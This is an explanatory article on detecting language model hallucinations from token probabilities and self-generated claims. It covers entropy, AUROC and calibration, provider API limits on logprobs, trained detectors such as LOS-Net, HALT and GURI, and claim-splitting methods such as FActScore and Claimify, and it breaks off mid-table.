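# Detecting language model hallucinations from token probabilities and self-generated explanations

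## What a detector looks for and what it can see

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These models can state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as facts. Some detectors check statements against an outside source, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine. Others rely only on evidence from the model itself. They use either the probabilities the model gave its words while writing or its replies when asked to judge or explain its answer. These detectors produce either a confidence score, which is higher for statements that are more likely true, or a risk score, which is higher for statements that are more likely false.

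### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

Researchers disagree on what counts as a "hallucination". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, applies the word to fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes text that contradicts itself. For a detector of false statements, it works better to define a hallucination more narrowly, as a false statement that the model presents as fact. A short story about a trip to Mars does not count, because it is not presented as fact.

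Following an earlier survey by Huang and colleagues, Alansari and Luqman separate factual errors from faithfulness errors. A factual error conflicts with real-world facts. In one of their examples, a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia (it is Riyadh). In another, it answers that Sarah Collins was the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022. The first error is easier to detect from token probabilities, because "Riyadh" could fill the same place in the sentence as "Jeddah" and a detector can look for it there. No name would correctly answer the Mars question, so a correct reply would have had to differ from the first word.

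A faithfulness error conflicts with a document that the user supplied. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that responds to a passage on how plastic pollution harms marine life by reporting that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. Comparing the answer with the passage is enough to find the error, without any knowledge of recycling. Faithfulness errors and factual errors can occur separately. A faithful summary of a false newspaper article repeats its false claims. Alansari and Luqman also describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be true but is missing from the source text.

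Alansari and Luqman also count disobeyed instructions and bad logic as faithfulness errors, for example answering 50 to 5+5×5. That answer is false as well (the correct answer is 30), so the limits of their category are a little unclear. From here on, "faithfulness error" means only a conflict with a supplied document.

### Where the probabilities come from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If one token scores 2.0, another scores 1.8 and the rest are negligible, the two get probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.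 The software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won her second Nobel Prize in 1910" contains one error, since she won the second prize in 1911. The table below shows the probabilities a model might have assigned to the words as it wrote the sentence. **These figures are invented**, and for simplicity each word counts as one token, although real models often split a year into several. Every word not in the table has a probability of 1.

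| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.97 | other cities, 0.03 | −0.030 | 0.135 |
| 1867 | 0.90 | other years, 0.10 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| won | 0.50 | "received", 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1910 | 0.55 | "1911", 0.45 | −0.598 | 0.688 |

Google's July 2025 developer tutorial *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines the log-probability, or logprob, as the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A logprob is 0 for a token that was certain and negative for every other token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny. Programmers therefore prefer logprobs, which can be added instead of multiplied.

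Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, describes the whole distribution at one position, with the sum running over all the tokens that could have come next. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and with two options it peaks at 0.693, when they are equally likely. Entropy does not depend on which token came out. If the model in the example had written "1911", the log-probability at that position would have been −0.799 and the entropy still 0.688. A detector that uses only the probability of the output would therefore have scored the true year as slightly more suspicious than the false one. Entropy also depends on how the probability is divided among the alternatives. The table treats "other years" as a single option, and if that 0.10 were spread evenly over ten years, the entropy at "1867" would rise from 0.325 to 0.555.

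### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about fact

The token with the lowest probability in the table is "won", which is correct. The model was evenly split between two verbs that mean the same thing in this sentence. At "1910" it was split between a false year and the true one, with almost identical probabilities. A detector that flags every token below some fixed probability cannot separate the two cases, because any cutoff high enough to flag "1910" also flags "won". Entropy does no better here. The central difficulty for every method that starts from token probabilities is that a continuation can be unlikely because the model lacks the fact or because there are many good ways to phrase it.

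The opposite failure, missing a wrong answer, is harder to fix. If the model had given "1910" a probability of 0.99, nothing in the table would have looked unusual. Alansari and Luqman report that uncertainty-based detectors often miss wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, and such answers are common enough to matter, partly because training tends to reward guessing.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, can help distinguish a change in wording from a change in fact. It estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Given "Curie won the prize in 1911" and "Curie received the prize in 1911", a good model might return 0.98 for implication and 0.01 for each of the other two. Changing the second year to 1910 should move most of the probability to contradiction. A detector can therefore swap in the alternatives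 at a position and check which swaps change the meaning. The entailment model is a trained network that makes mistakes, and the detector inherits them.

Another way around the problem is to ask the model directly whether it is true that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910. If it can only answer "true" or "false", probability is no longer split among synonyms. It also helps to judge claims one at a time. A claim is a short statement that can be true or false by itself. The Curie sentence contains at least three (the birthplace, the birth year and the year of the prize), and a detector has to separate them before it can locate the error.

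### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives risk scores to five claims. The two false claims score 0.8 and 0.4, and the three true ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random false claim has a higher risk score than a random true claim. The five claims form six pairs of one false and one true claim, and the false claim scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

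AUROC needs no threshold, but a product that flags or deletes claims does. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags the claims at 0.8 and 0.6. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are really false, here one of two, or 50%. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags, also one of two. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both false claims at the price of the same single false alarm, which brings recall to 100% and precision to 67%. Lower it again to 0.15 and precision drops back to 50%, with nothing left to gain in recall. (Some papers count true claims as the target instead, and then the same detector gets different figures.)

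Unlike AUROC, precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose there were ten times as many true claims, with the same scores. The AUROC would still be 83% and recall at a threshold of 0.5 would still be 50%, but the detector would flag ten true claims and one false one, for a precision of 9%. A detector with a good AUROC on a test set full of errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a model that is usually right.

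A detector is well calibrated if its confidence in claims matches how often they are true. Of 100 claims with a confidence of 70%, about 70 should be true. If only 50 are, the detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Halving all five risk scores above would change the calibration but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration therefore matters to anyone who wants to show users a percentage instead of a ranking.

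### What the model's owner lets through

With black-box access, a detector gets only the text. Gray-box access adds the token probabilities and usually a list of the most probable tokens at each position, including those the model did not output. White-box access adds the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network. In the Curie example, a gray-box detector gets the sentence, the probability of 0.55 for "1910" and, if the list includes at least two candidates, the alternative "1911". Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, has white-box access to it. For a closed model, the company decides what its API (the interface through which other programs call the model) returns.

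In late 2026, most of the newest closed models return only text. OpenAI limits access to token probabilities when a model uses reasoning, the text it writes for itself before its final answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request that does not set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so gray-box detectors cannot be used on them. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so they return no probabilities either if the GPT-6 rule applies to them.

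Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's SDK, but this compatibility layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field empty (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*). xAI's API can return log-probabilities for up to eight candidate tokens per position, but not for Grok 4.20 or any newer model (xAI, *Chat Completions*).

The evidence for Google's Gemini is less official. Google presented the logprobs feature in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that logprobs requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs and asked whether the change was a bug. According to the reply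 on Google's developer forum, the change was intended and covered all 3.X models.

APIs that provide token probabilities return them for only a short list of candidates at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page from before GPT-6, gives a limit of 20, and LangChain, a software library for building on language models, lists the same limit for Gemini. An entropy computed from 20 candidates leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which matters little unless those other tokens hold a significant share of the probability. Requests within the documented limit can also fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the output token but often failed with a server error when asked for two or more candidates.

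A detector also has to handle smaller problems in the data that providers return. OpenAI reports a log-probability of −9999.0 for any output token outside the 20 most likely, and one such placeholder in a 20-token answer lowers the average to about −500. Google Cloud's *Logprobs Result* warns that the token the model output may be missing from the list of top candidates, so a detector has to read the fields for both. xAI's newer Grok models ignore requests for log-probabilities without returning an error, so a detector has to check for missing values.

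Reasoning would weaken the signal even if every company returned token probabilities. Suppose a model considers both 1910 and 1911 in its reasoning and concludes 1910. It then mostly copies that conclusion into the final answer, so "1910" may get a probability close to 1. The uncertainty is in the reasoning tokens, which OpenAI's API does not show. xAI's API does have a response field for the reasoning trace, and Anthropic's native API can return a summary of Claude's thinking.

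Gray-box detection therefore applies today mainly to open-weight models, older closed models and the cheaper OpenAI models with reasoning switched off. For other models, a developer can question the model through prompts or sample several answers to the same question. The developer can also feed the finished answer to an open-weight model and read the probabilities there, but these measure how predictable the text is to a different model, which may not have learned the same facts.

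## Scoring an answer from its token probabilities

The simplest gray-box detectors reduce all the token probabilities in an answer to a single number. They need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities when it generates the answer. Newer detectors pass the probabilities to a small neural network trained on examples of true and false answers.

### Five simple scores

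In the formulas below, pₜ is the probability of the token the model generated at position t, Hₜ is the entropy at that position, and T is the number of tokens. The last column shows the result of each formula for the four uncertain words in the Curie sentence: "Warsaw" (0.97), "1867" (0.90), "won" (0.50) and "1910" (0.55).

| Score | Formula | Value for the four words |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Σ ln pₜ | −1.43 |
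| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ | −0.36 |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ) | 1.43 |
| Minimum token probability | min pₜ | 0.50 |
| Mean entropy | (1/T) Σ Hₜ | 0.46 |

(That 1.43 turns up twice is a coincidence.)

The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of the whole text's probability, and that probability is 0.24 here. The main weakness of this score is that a long answer tends to do worse than a short one, even if every word in it is true, because every token that is less than certain lowers the score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes short answers as "automatically less uncertain than long answers".

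Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, which has the opposite problem. One false word in a long, otherwise predictable answer can have little effect on the mean. The full Curie sentence has 16 words, and 12 of them have a probability of 1. Over all 16, the mean log-probability is −0.09 instead of −0.36, although the uncertainty about the year is the same.

The mean also depends on how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides a word. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.5. If the name is one token, its mean log-probability is −0.69. If it is three tokens and the last two are nearly certain given the first, the mean is −0.23. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of methods that trace a model's output back to its training data, encountered this problem when comparing pairs of sentences, because "himself" was two tokens and the other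 reflexive pronouns were one. The study used the plain sum as its main score, on the grounds that normalizing for length only replaces one bias with another. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) gives a similar warning.

Perplexity contains the same information as the mean log-probability. It ranks answers in the reverse order, so its AUROC as a risk score equals the mean log-probability's AUROC as a confidence score. Perplexity is easier to interpret, however. A model that split its probability evenly between two tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 2, and one that was always certain would have a perplexity of 1.

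The minimum token probability avoids the dilution because a single doubtful word can set the score, however long the answer is. But in the Curie sentence, the lowest probability belongs to the harmless word "won", not the false year. The minimum also tends to fall as answers get longer, because there are more places where an unusual but harmless word can occur.

Mean entropy is the same whether the model writes "1910" or "1911". Unlike the mean log-probability, it does not give the true sentence a higher risk score than the false one, but it cannot be used to tell which is false. Some detectors use the maximum entropy instead of the mean. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about medical images, includes both measures. In the Curie sentence, the maximum is again at "won", by a margin of 0.005.

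All five scores mix doubt about wording with doubt about fact. If the model had been certain of the verb, the perplexity of the four words would have been 1.20 instead of 1.43, even with the same doubt about the year. TokenSAR is meant to correct for this by weighting each token by how much deleting it changes the answer's meaning. With Rₜ as the weight, the score is Σ (−ln pₜ) Rₜ / Σ Rₜ. Suppose "won" gets a weight of 0.05, "1910" gets 0.35 and the other two words get 0.30 each (invented numbers again). The verb then accounts for 12% of the total risk score instead of 49%, and the year for 74% instead of 42%. The score now mostly reflects doubt about the year, though it would still be higher for "1911" than for "1910".

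*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity on 17 datasets with four recent open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. GPT-4o-mini labeled the responses using reference answers. Depending on the model, the AUROC was 67% to 76% for question answering and 54% to 64% for summaries. The highest AUROC was 83%, for Llama 3.1 8B on calls to software tools, and the lowest was 51%, barely above chance, for Llama 3.2 3B on science problems. A result for one task and model therefore may not hold for another.

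### The origin in machine translation

Mean log-probability was useful for detecting hallucinations in machine translation before chatbots became common. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a German-to-English translation model and ran a range of detectors on its translations of about 1.3 million sentences that it had not seen in training. Professional translators judged 3,415 of these translations, chosen largely because some detector had rated them poorly, and found 294 hallucinations. Mean log-probability was the best of the detectors that don't need a human translation for comparison, and it performed about as well as COMET, a quality metric that does need one.

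Guerreiro and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination only if it had become detached from the source text, and they excluded mistranslated names and dates. In one of their examples, a German sentence about expensive bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became an English sentence about a hotel near the train station. When most of a sentence is wrong, averaging token probabilities over it probably does little harm, but we can't infer from this that averaging works for an answer with one false detail.

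Mean log-probability still produced many false alarms. In a sample of 200 translations it had flagged, 33% were correct. The researchers had the model produce ten alternatives for each flagged translation and used a quality metric to select the best, which raised the share of correct translations to 85%.

### The first token of a short answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use just one position. When a question has a short answer, such as a name, the first token often settles which answer the model will give. Their method lets the model answer once, always taking the most probable token, and skips any spaces, punctuation or prefixes such as "Answer:". At the first token with real content, it takes the 100 most probable candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy H. First-token confidence is then

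φ = 1 − H / ln 100.

It is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 candidates are equally likely.

Suppose someone asks a model for the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize, and it gives "1910" a probability of 0.55 and "1911" the remaining 0.45. The entropy is 0.688 and φ is 0.85. The model is split almost evenly between the two years, even though φ looks high. The score can rank answers, but it is not the probability that an answer is right. If the tokenizer splits both years into "191" and a final digit, the two answers share their first token, so φ is close to 1 and misses the uncertainty in the second token.

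Gabriel and Wang tested the score with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. The prompt asked for as few words as possible, and the models had no documents to consult. A larger Qwen model judged the answers. The average AUROC was 82.0%, with 87.5% on PopQA and 76.4% on TriviaQA. Sampling ten more answers per question and counting how many agreed in meaning with the first gave 79.3% and required about eleven times as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching.

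Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a score that only tracked length could seem better at detecting errors than it is. Gabriel and Wang checked for this by computing the correlation between φ and answer length, controlling for whether the answer was correct. The correlation was close to zero on PopQA. On TriviaQA, it was about −0.18 for Llama and Mistral, which is too small to explain the result.

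The score cannot catch a false answer that the model gives with high confidence, as Gabriel and Wang acknowledge. They also did not test long answers, languages other than English, larger models or questions with supplied documents. The first token of a long answer may be just "The" or "Marie", which gives a detector very little information. They did not compare φ with the sequence log-probability either, so their results do not show that the first token works better than an average over the answer. The score uses 100 candidates, which is more than commercial APIs usually return. A version with 20 is easy to define, but they report no results for it.

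### Learning from four statistics

A developer can train a classifier on answers labeled true or false instead of choosing one formula. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, did this with only four numbers per text. The numbers come from a second model, the evaluator, which computes the probability it would have given each token in the finished text, so the method can be used even if the model that wrote the text returns no probabilities.

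With p*ₜ as the highest and p⁻ₜ as the lowest probability in the evaluator's vocabulary at position t, the four features are:

- the minimum token probability, min pₜ
- the mean token probability, (1/T) Σ pₜ
- the maximum deviation, max (p*ₜ − pₜ), which is large if the text contains a token where the evaluator strongly favored another one
- the minimum spread, min (p*ₜ − p⁻ₜ).

If the evaluator had the same probabilities as the model in the Curie example, the features for the four words would be 0.50, 0.73, 0 and 0.50. The deviation is 0 because no alternative was more probable than the word in the text. If the text had "1911" instead of "1910", the deviation would be 0.10. The lowest probability in a large vocabulary is almost exactly 0, so the spread is nearly equal to the evaluator's top probability at its least certain position.

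The researchers fed these features to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. One of their test sets was HaluEval, which pairs correct texts with false ones generated by ChatGPT. They trained on 10% of the examples for each task and tested on the rest. The neural network was 98% accurate on summaries and 95% accurate on question answering with the best evaluators, but at most 66% accurate on dialogue.

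Those first two figures are misleading. When Quevedo and colleagues withheld the source article or the question from the evaluator, accuracy reached 99% on summaries and 96% on question answering, even though no one can check a summary against an article they don't have. The classifier had most likely learned to recognize how the false texts in HaluEval were worded, and the researchers also suspect a pattern of this kind. On about 6,000 plain true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals, the method did worse than the existing baselines.

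Accuracy was also misleading on general user queries, but for a different reason. The network scored 81% by assigning almost every response to the more common class, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 1%. Both problems can affect any trained detector, so it matters where the labels come from and how often each label occurs.

### Learning from all the candidates

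The four features leave out most of what an API with token probabilities returns. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 may belong to one other token or be spread over dozens of tokens with 0.01 each. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be the model's first choice among many weak candidates, or random sampling may have picked it over more probable tokens.

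Their detector, LOS-Net, distinguishes these cases. At each position, it takes the K highest probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest. It also encodes the output token's probability p and its rank r (scaled to between −1 and 1) as p·r·w₁ + p·w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are vectors learned in training. A small transformer with about one million parameters processes the positions in order and produces one score for the whole answer in around 10⁻⁵ seconds. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that a network of this kind can approximate the mean, minimum and maximum of the token probabilities arbitrarily closely, so in principle training can recover those scores when they work best.

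For training, the researchers had a model answer 10,000 questions from a dataset and labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. They used three datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; a set of questions about which actor played a given role; and IMDB, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On HotpotQA, LOS-Net had an AUROC of 72.9% for Mistral 7B and 72.6% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 63% and 67% for the best simple scores. On the questions about actors, it beat the best simple scores by 6 points for Mistral but only by about 2 for Llama.

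The strongest result was on IMDB, where the method reached 94.7% for Mistral against 62% for the best baseline. IMDB has less to do with factual errors than the other two datasets, since misreading a review is a classification mistake. Most of the gain on IMDB also came from training itself, because a transformer that received only the probabilities and ranks of the output tokens, without the other candidates, reached 89.6%. On HotpotQA, the same transformer reached 69.7% for Mistral, and including the other candidates added about 3 points.

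LOS-Net normally used K = 1,000, far more than any commercial API returns, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly with K = 10. A bigger problem was that a hallucination detector trained on one model or dataset did not beat the simple probability scores when applied to another without further training. After less than a minute of additional training, it beat them in 15 of 18 cases for new models and 15 of 18 for new datasets, but this training required labeled answers from the new model or dataset.

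### Reading the probabilities as a time series

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, work with 20 log-probabilities per position, the number that OpenAI's API allows. Their detector treats an answer like a series of measurements over time. At every position it receives the log-probabilities of the output token and its top 19 alternatives, plus five numbers derived from them:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
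- the rank of the output token
- the entropy of the 20 candidates after rescaling
- the same entropy without the output token
- the change since the previous position in how evenly the probability was divided between the output token and its strongest rival.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, reads these 25 numbers per position both forward and backward, so it needs the finished answer. The detector then selects the 15% of positions where the network's internal signal is strongest, averages them and converts the result into a probability of hallucination. This selection limits the dilution that affects a plain average. The whole network has about 5 million parameters.

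For training and testing, Shapiro and colleagues combined four existing datasets into a benchmark with ten groups of tasks. They trained on about 60,000 responses from four of the groups, such as summaries and question answering. They did not train on the other six, which were mostly reasoning tasks, but used some examples from them to choose settings and the threshold. The labels come partly from people and partly from a mixture of rules, GPT-4 and human review. Because other models had generated most of the responses, the researchers ran the responses through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its log-probabilities, much as Quevedo and colleagues did with their evaluators.

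HALT reached a macro-F1 of 67.0. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for true and false responses, so a detector gains little by always choosing the more common label. A text classifier trained on the same responses, without probabilities, reached 61.9, and perplexity reached 34.0. Much of the gap between HALT and perplexity comes from using one threshold for all ten groups, which gave nearly every response in some groups the same perplexity label. The difference is smaller in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, HALT had an AUROC of 70.7% and perplexity 63.0%. A text classifier trained on RAGTruth had 82.6%.

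The order of the positions seems to matter. Classifiers that received only summary statistics of each response reached a macro-F1 of at most 43.0, while all the networks that read the full sequence scored at least 55. Response length alone does not explain the result, since it predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 56%, compared with 72% for HALT. On code generation, however, a threshold on the average entropy of the alternatives scored 66.7, while HALT scored 47.7.

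How HALT compares with LOS-Net depends on the test conditions. When LOS-Net was rebuilt with about as many parameters as HALT and trained on the same data with 20 candidates, it reached a macro-F1 of 61.3. With its own setup and training data from the dataset being tested, LOS-Net did better than HALT, with an AUROC of 69% against 65% on HotpotQA and 77% against 66% on the film roles. HALT was not trained on either dataset, and in this test it scored answers that Llama had written itself.

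A HALT detector does not transfer well to models other than the one whose probabilities it was trained on. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0, not far above the 50.7 they give for random guessing. They recommend training a new detector for each model, which takes minutes on one graphics processor once the labeled data exist.

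### Adding the identity of the tokens

LOS-Net and HALT receive the probabilities of the candidates but not the words themselves. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, show why this loses information. A model may split its probability between "big" and "small", which differ in meaning, or between "big" and "huge", which mean nearly the same thing. If both pairs have the same probabilities, a detector that receives only numbers gets the same input in both cases and must give both the same score, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. In the Curie sentence, the pairs "won" and "received" and "1910" and "1911" are very close to such a case.

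The GURI detector uses the text of each candidate token as well as its probability. It takes the ten most probable candidates at each position and splits each one into pieces, using the same tokenizer for every language model. Each piece has its own fixed vector of 3,072 random numbers. GURI averages the vectors of a candidate's pieces and attaches the candidate's log-probability, and a small network compresses the result into one number. A separate, similar network processes the output token. A transformer modeled on LOS-Net then takes the resulting sequence and estimates the probability that the whole answer is factual. The transformer and both small networks are trained together on labeled answers.

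The tests covered three models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B) and three question sets (HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions). Each question from Natural Questions came with a passage that contains the answer. The mean AUROC over the nine combinations of model and question set was 79.09% for GURI and 72.09% for LOS-Net, and GURI scored higher in all nine. Simple scores, such as the mean or minimum probability, averaged about 60% when the best of several was chosen for each combination.

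They repeated the comparison on GPT-4.1, an older closed model whose API returns candidate tokens and their probabilities. GURI had a mean AUROC of 71.84%, compared with 67.39% for LOS-Net. It scored 8 points higher on Natural Questions and 6 points higher on HotpotQA, but slightly lower on TriviaQA.

What GURI learns from the words is less clear. The researchers had expected vectors from a trained language model, which tend to place words with related meanings close together, to work better than random ones, but the random vectors did better in all nine combinations. Apart from shared word pieces, a random vector for "huge" is no closer to the one for "big" than to the one for "small". With these vectors, GURI therefore cannot recognize an unfamiliar pair as synonyms and has to learn from the training answers which candidates tend to appear alongside errors. The useful identities were those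 of the alternatives, because a version without the identity of the output token did at least as well as the full detector. The experiments support the claim that identities carry extra information, but do not show that GURI separates wording from fact.

The labels are also crude. An answer counted as factual if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, even inside an unrelated word, while a refusal usually counted as a hallucination. The researchers forced the open models to continue to 100 tokens even if their answer ended sooner, and a match in the extra text also counted as factual. They also adjusted the log-probabilities with statistics from the full vocabulary, which APIs do not provide. The GPT-4.1 test used neither the forced continuation nor the adjustment, so its smaller improvement is the better guide to what a developer could expect from an API.

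Goldshtein and colleagues then applied each trained detector to new models and datasets without retraining it. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent for the three open models. The figures for a new model on the same dataset are averages of the paper's 18 individual results. The simple scores did not have to transfer, because the researchers chose the best one for each combination of model and dataset.

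| What changed after training | Best simple score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| Model | 60.2 | 57.0 | 69.2 |
| Dataset, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 62.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Both, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 62.3 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Dataset, to or from Natural Questions | 59.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Both, to or from Natural Questions | 59.1 | 51.6 | 51.0 |

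GURI handles a change of model much better than LOS-Net, beating it in 17 of 18 cases. The shared tokenizer and vectors probably help, because the same word has the same code whichever model produced it. The exception was a detector trained on Ministral's answers to HotpotQA, which had an AUROC of 49.7% on Llama's answers to the same questions. The researchers found no explanation for this.

When both the model and the dataset changed, GURI's advantage over the simple scores disappeared. Both trained detectors did even worse, scoring close to chance, when they were trained on questions with a supplied passage and tested on questions without one, or the reverse. Goldshtein and colleagues point out that the dataset also changed in these tests, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the drop. Either way, a developer without labeled answers from the intended task would have done better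 with a simple average or minimum.

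## Splitting an answer into claims and matching them to tokens

A single score is of little use for a long answer, because most long answers are partly true. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write biographies and counted about 35 facts in each, or 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some facts but not others. If each of 35 facts had an independent 95% chance of being true, only 17% of the biographies would be free of errors. A detector that labeled whole biographies true or false would then have to reject most of them, without showing readers which facts to doubt.

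Many detectors therefore split the answer into claims first. Written out in full, the three in the Curie sentence are:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910.

### From text to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, Microsoft Research, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that follows all the usual steps. Ordinary software first divides the answer into sentences. In their tests, Metropolitansky and Larson also split the text at line breaks, because bulleted items often have no final period and would otherwise run together. A language model does the remaining steps one sentence at a time, and is also given the user's question and the five preceding sentences.

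In the selection step, the model decides whether a sentence contains anything that can be checked and removes the parts that can't. For example, it cuts "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star that reaches "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the number. The Curie sentence passes unchanged. If it had ended with "which makes her an inspiration to us all", the model should have cut those words. Claimify runs this step three times and keeps the sentence only if the model finds something to check in at least two of the runs.

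The next step resolves pronouns and other ambiguities. If the sentence had started with "She was born", the model would have taken Curie's name from an earlier sentence. Grammar can be ambiguous too. A sentence that credits AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies may mean that both companies saw both advances, or that each saw one. If the context doesn't settle the question, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids guesses, but a detector can't flag errors in a dropped sentence.

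In the last step, the model splits the sentence into claims and puts any added context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets help a gray-box detector because they mark words that may have no matching tokens in the sentence.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". The Curie sentence also implies that she won at least two Nobel Prizes, which some methods would list as a fourth claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adds that a fixed splitting rule works poorly when some passages contain many more facts than others.

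### How the main methods compare

In FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, software divides the answer into sentences, and then InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks each sentence into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each. Human experts who revised the output split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model divided the text too finely more often than too coarsely. Many facts also kept their pronouns, as in "She has appeared in ASAP" (a television show).

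Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that atomic facts are often too small to check. In one of their examples, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson claims that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A fact-checker could confirm this claim with a page about an athlete of the same name. They propose that a claim should contain just enough context to identify the people and events in it. Their method first asks GPT-4 Turbo whether it knows of several people or things with the subject's name. If so, the model adds a detail such as a profession or birth year.

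Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A result counted as correct only if both the verdict and the person in the evidence were right. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic facts and 74.7% for molecular facts. A plain instruction to add context gave slightly higher accuracy, 76.2%, but often added too much context. In a sample of 25 claims, they judged that 52% of the molecular facts had the right amount of context, compared with 16% of the claims from the plain instruction.

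Adding context to a claim can make a detector flag correct details along with an error. Gunjal and Durrett show a rewrite that turns "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about a compilation album. If the album were not a compilation, a detector would flag the release date too, even if the date were correct. In a separate test on 812 claims from ChatGPT, 9.6% of the rewrites from the plain instruction had this problem, compared with 1.7% for a more cautious prompt from SAFE, a fact-checking system. Metropolitansky and Larson also object to molecular facts because the added details can come from the model's memory instead of the answer. This is a particular concern for hallucination detection because the splitter could add its own hallucination.

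Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with SAFE, DnD and VeriScore on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. SAFE adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and supplies missing context in a second prompt. DnD splits the text and supplies the context in one prompt. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be verified. The last column leaves out sentences from which a method extracted no claims.

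| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Claims per sentence |
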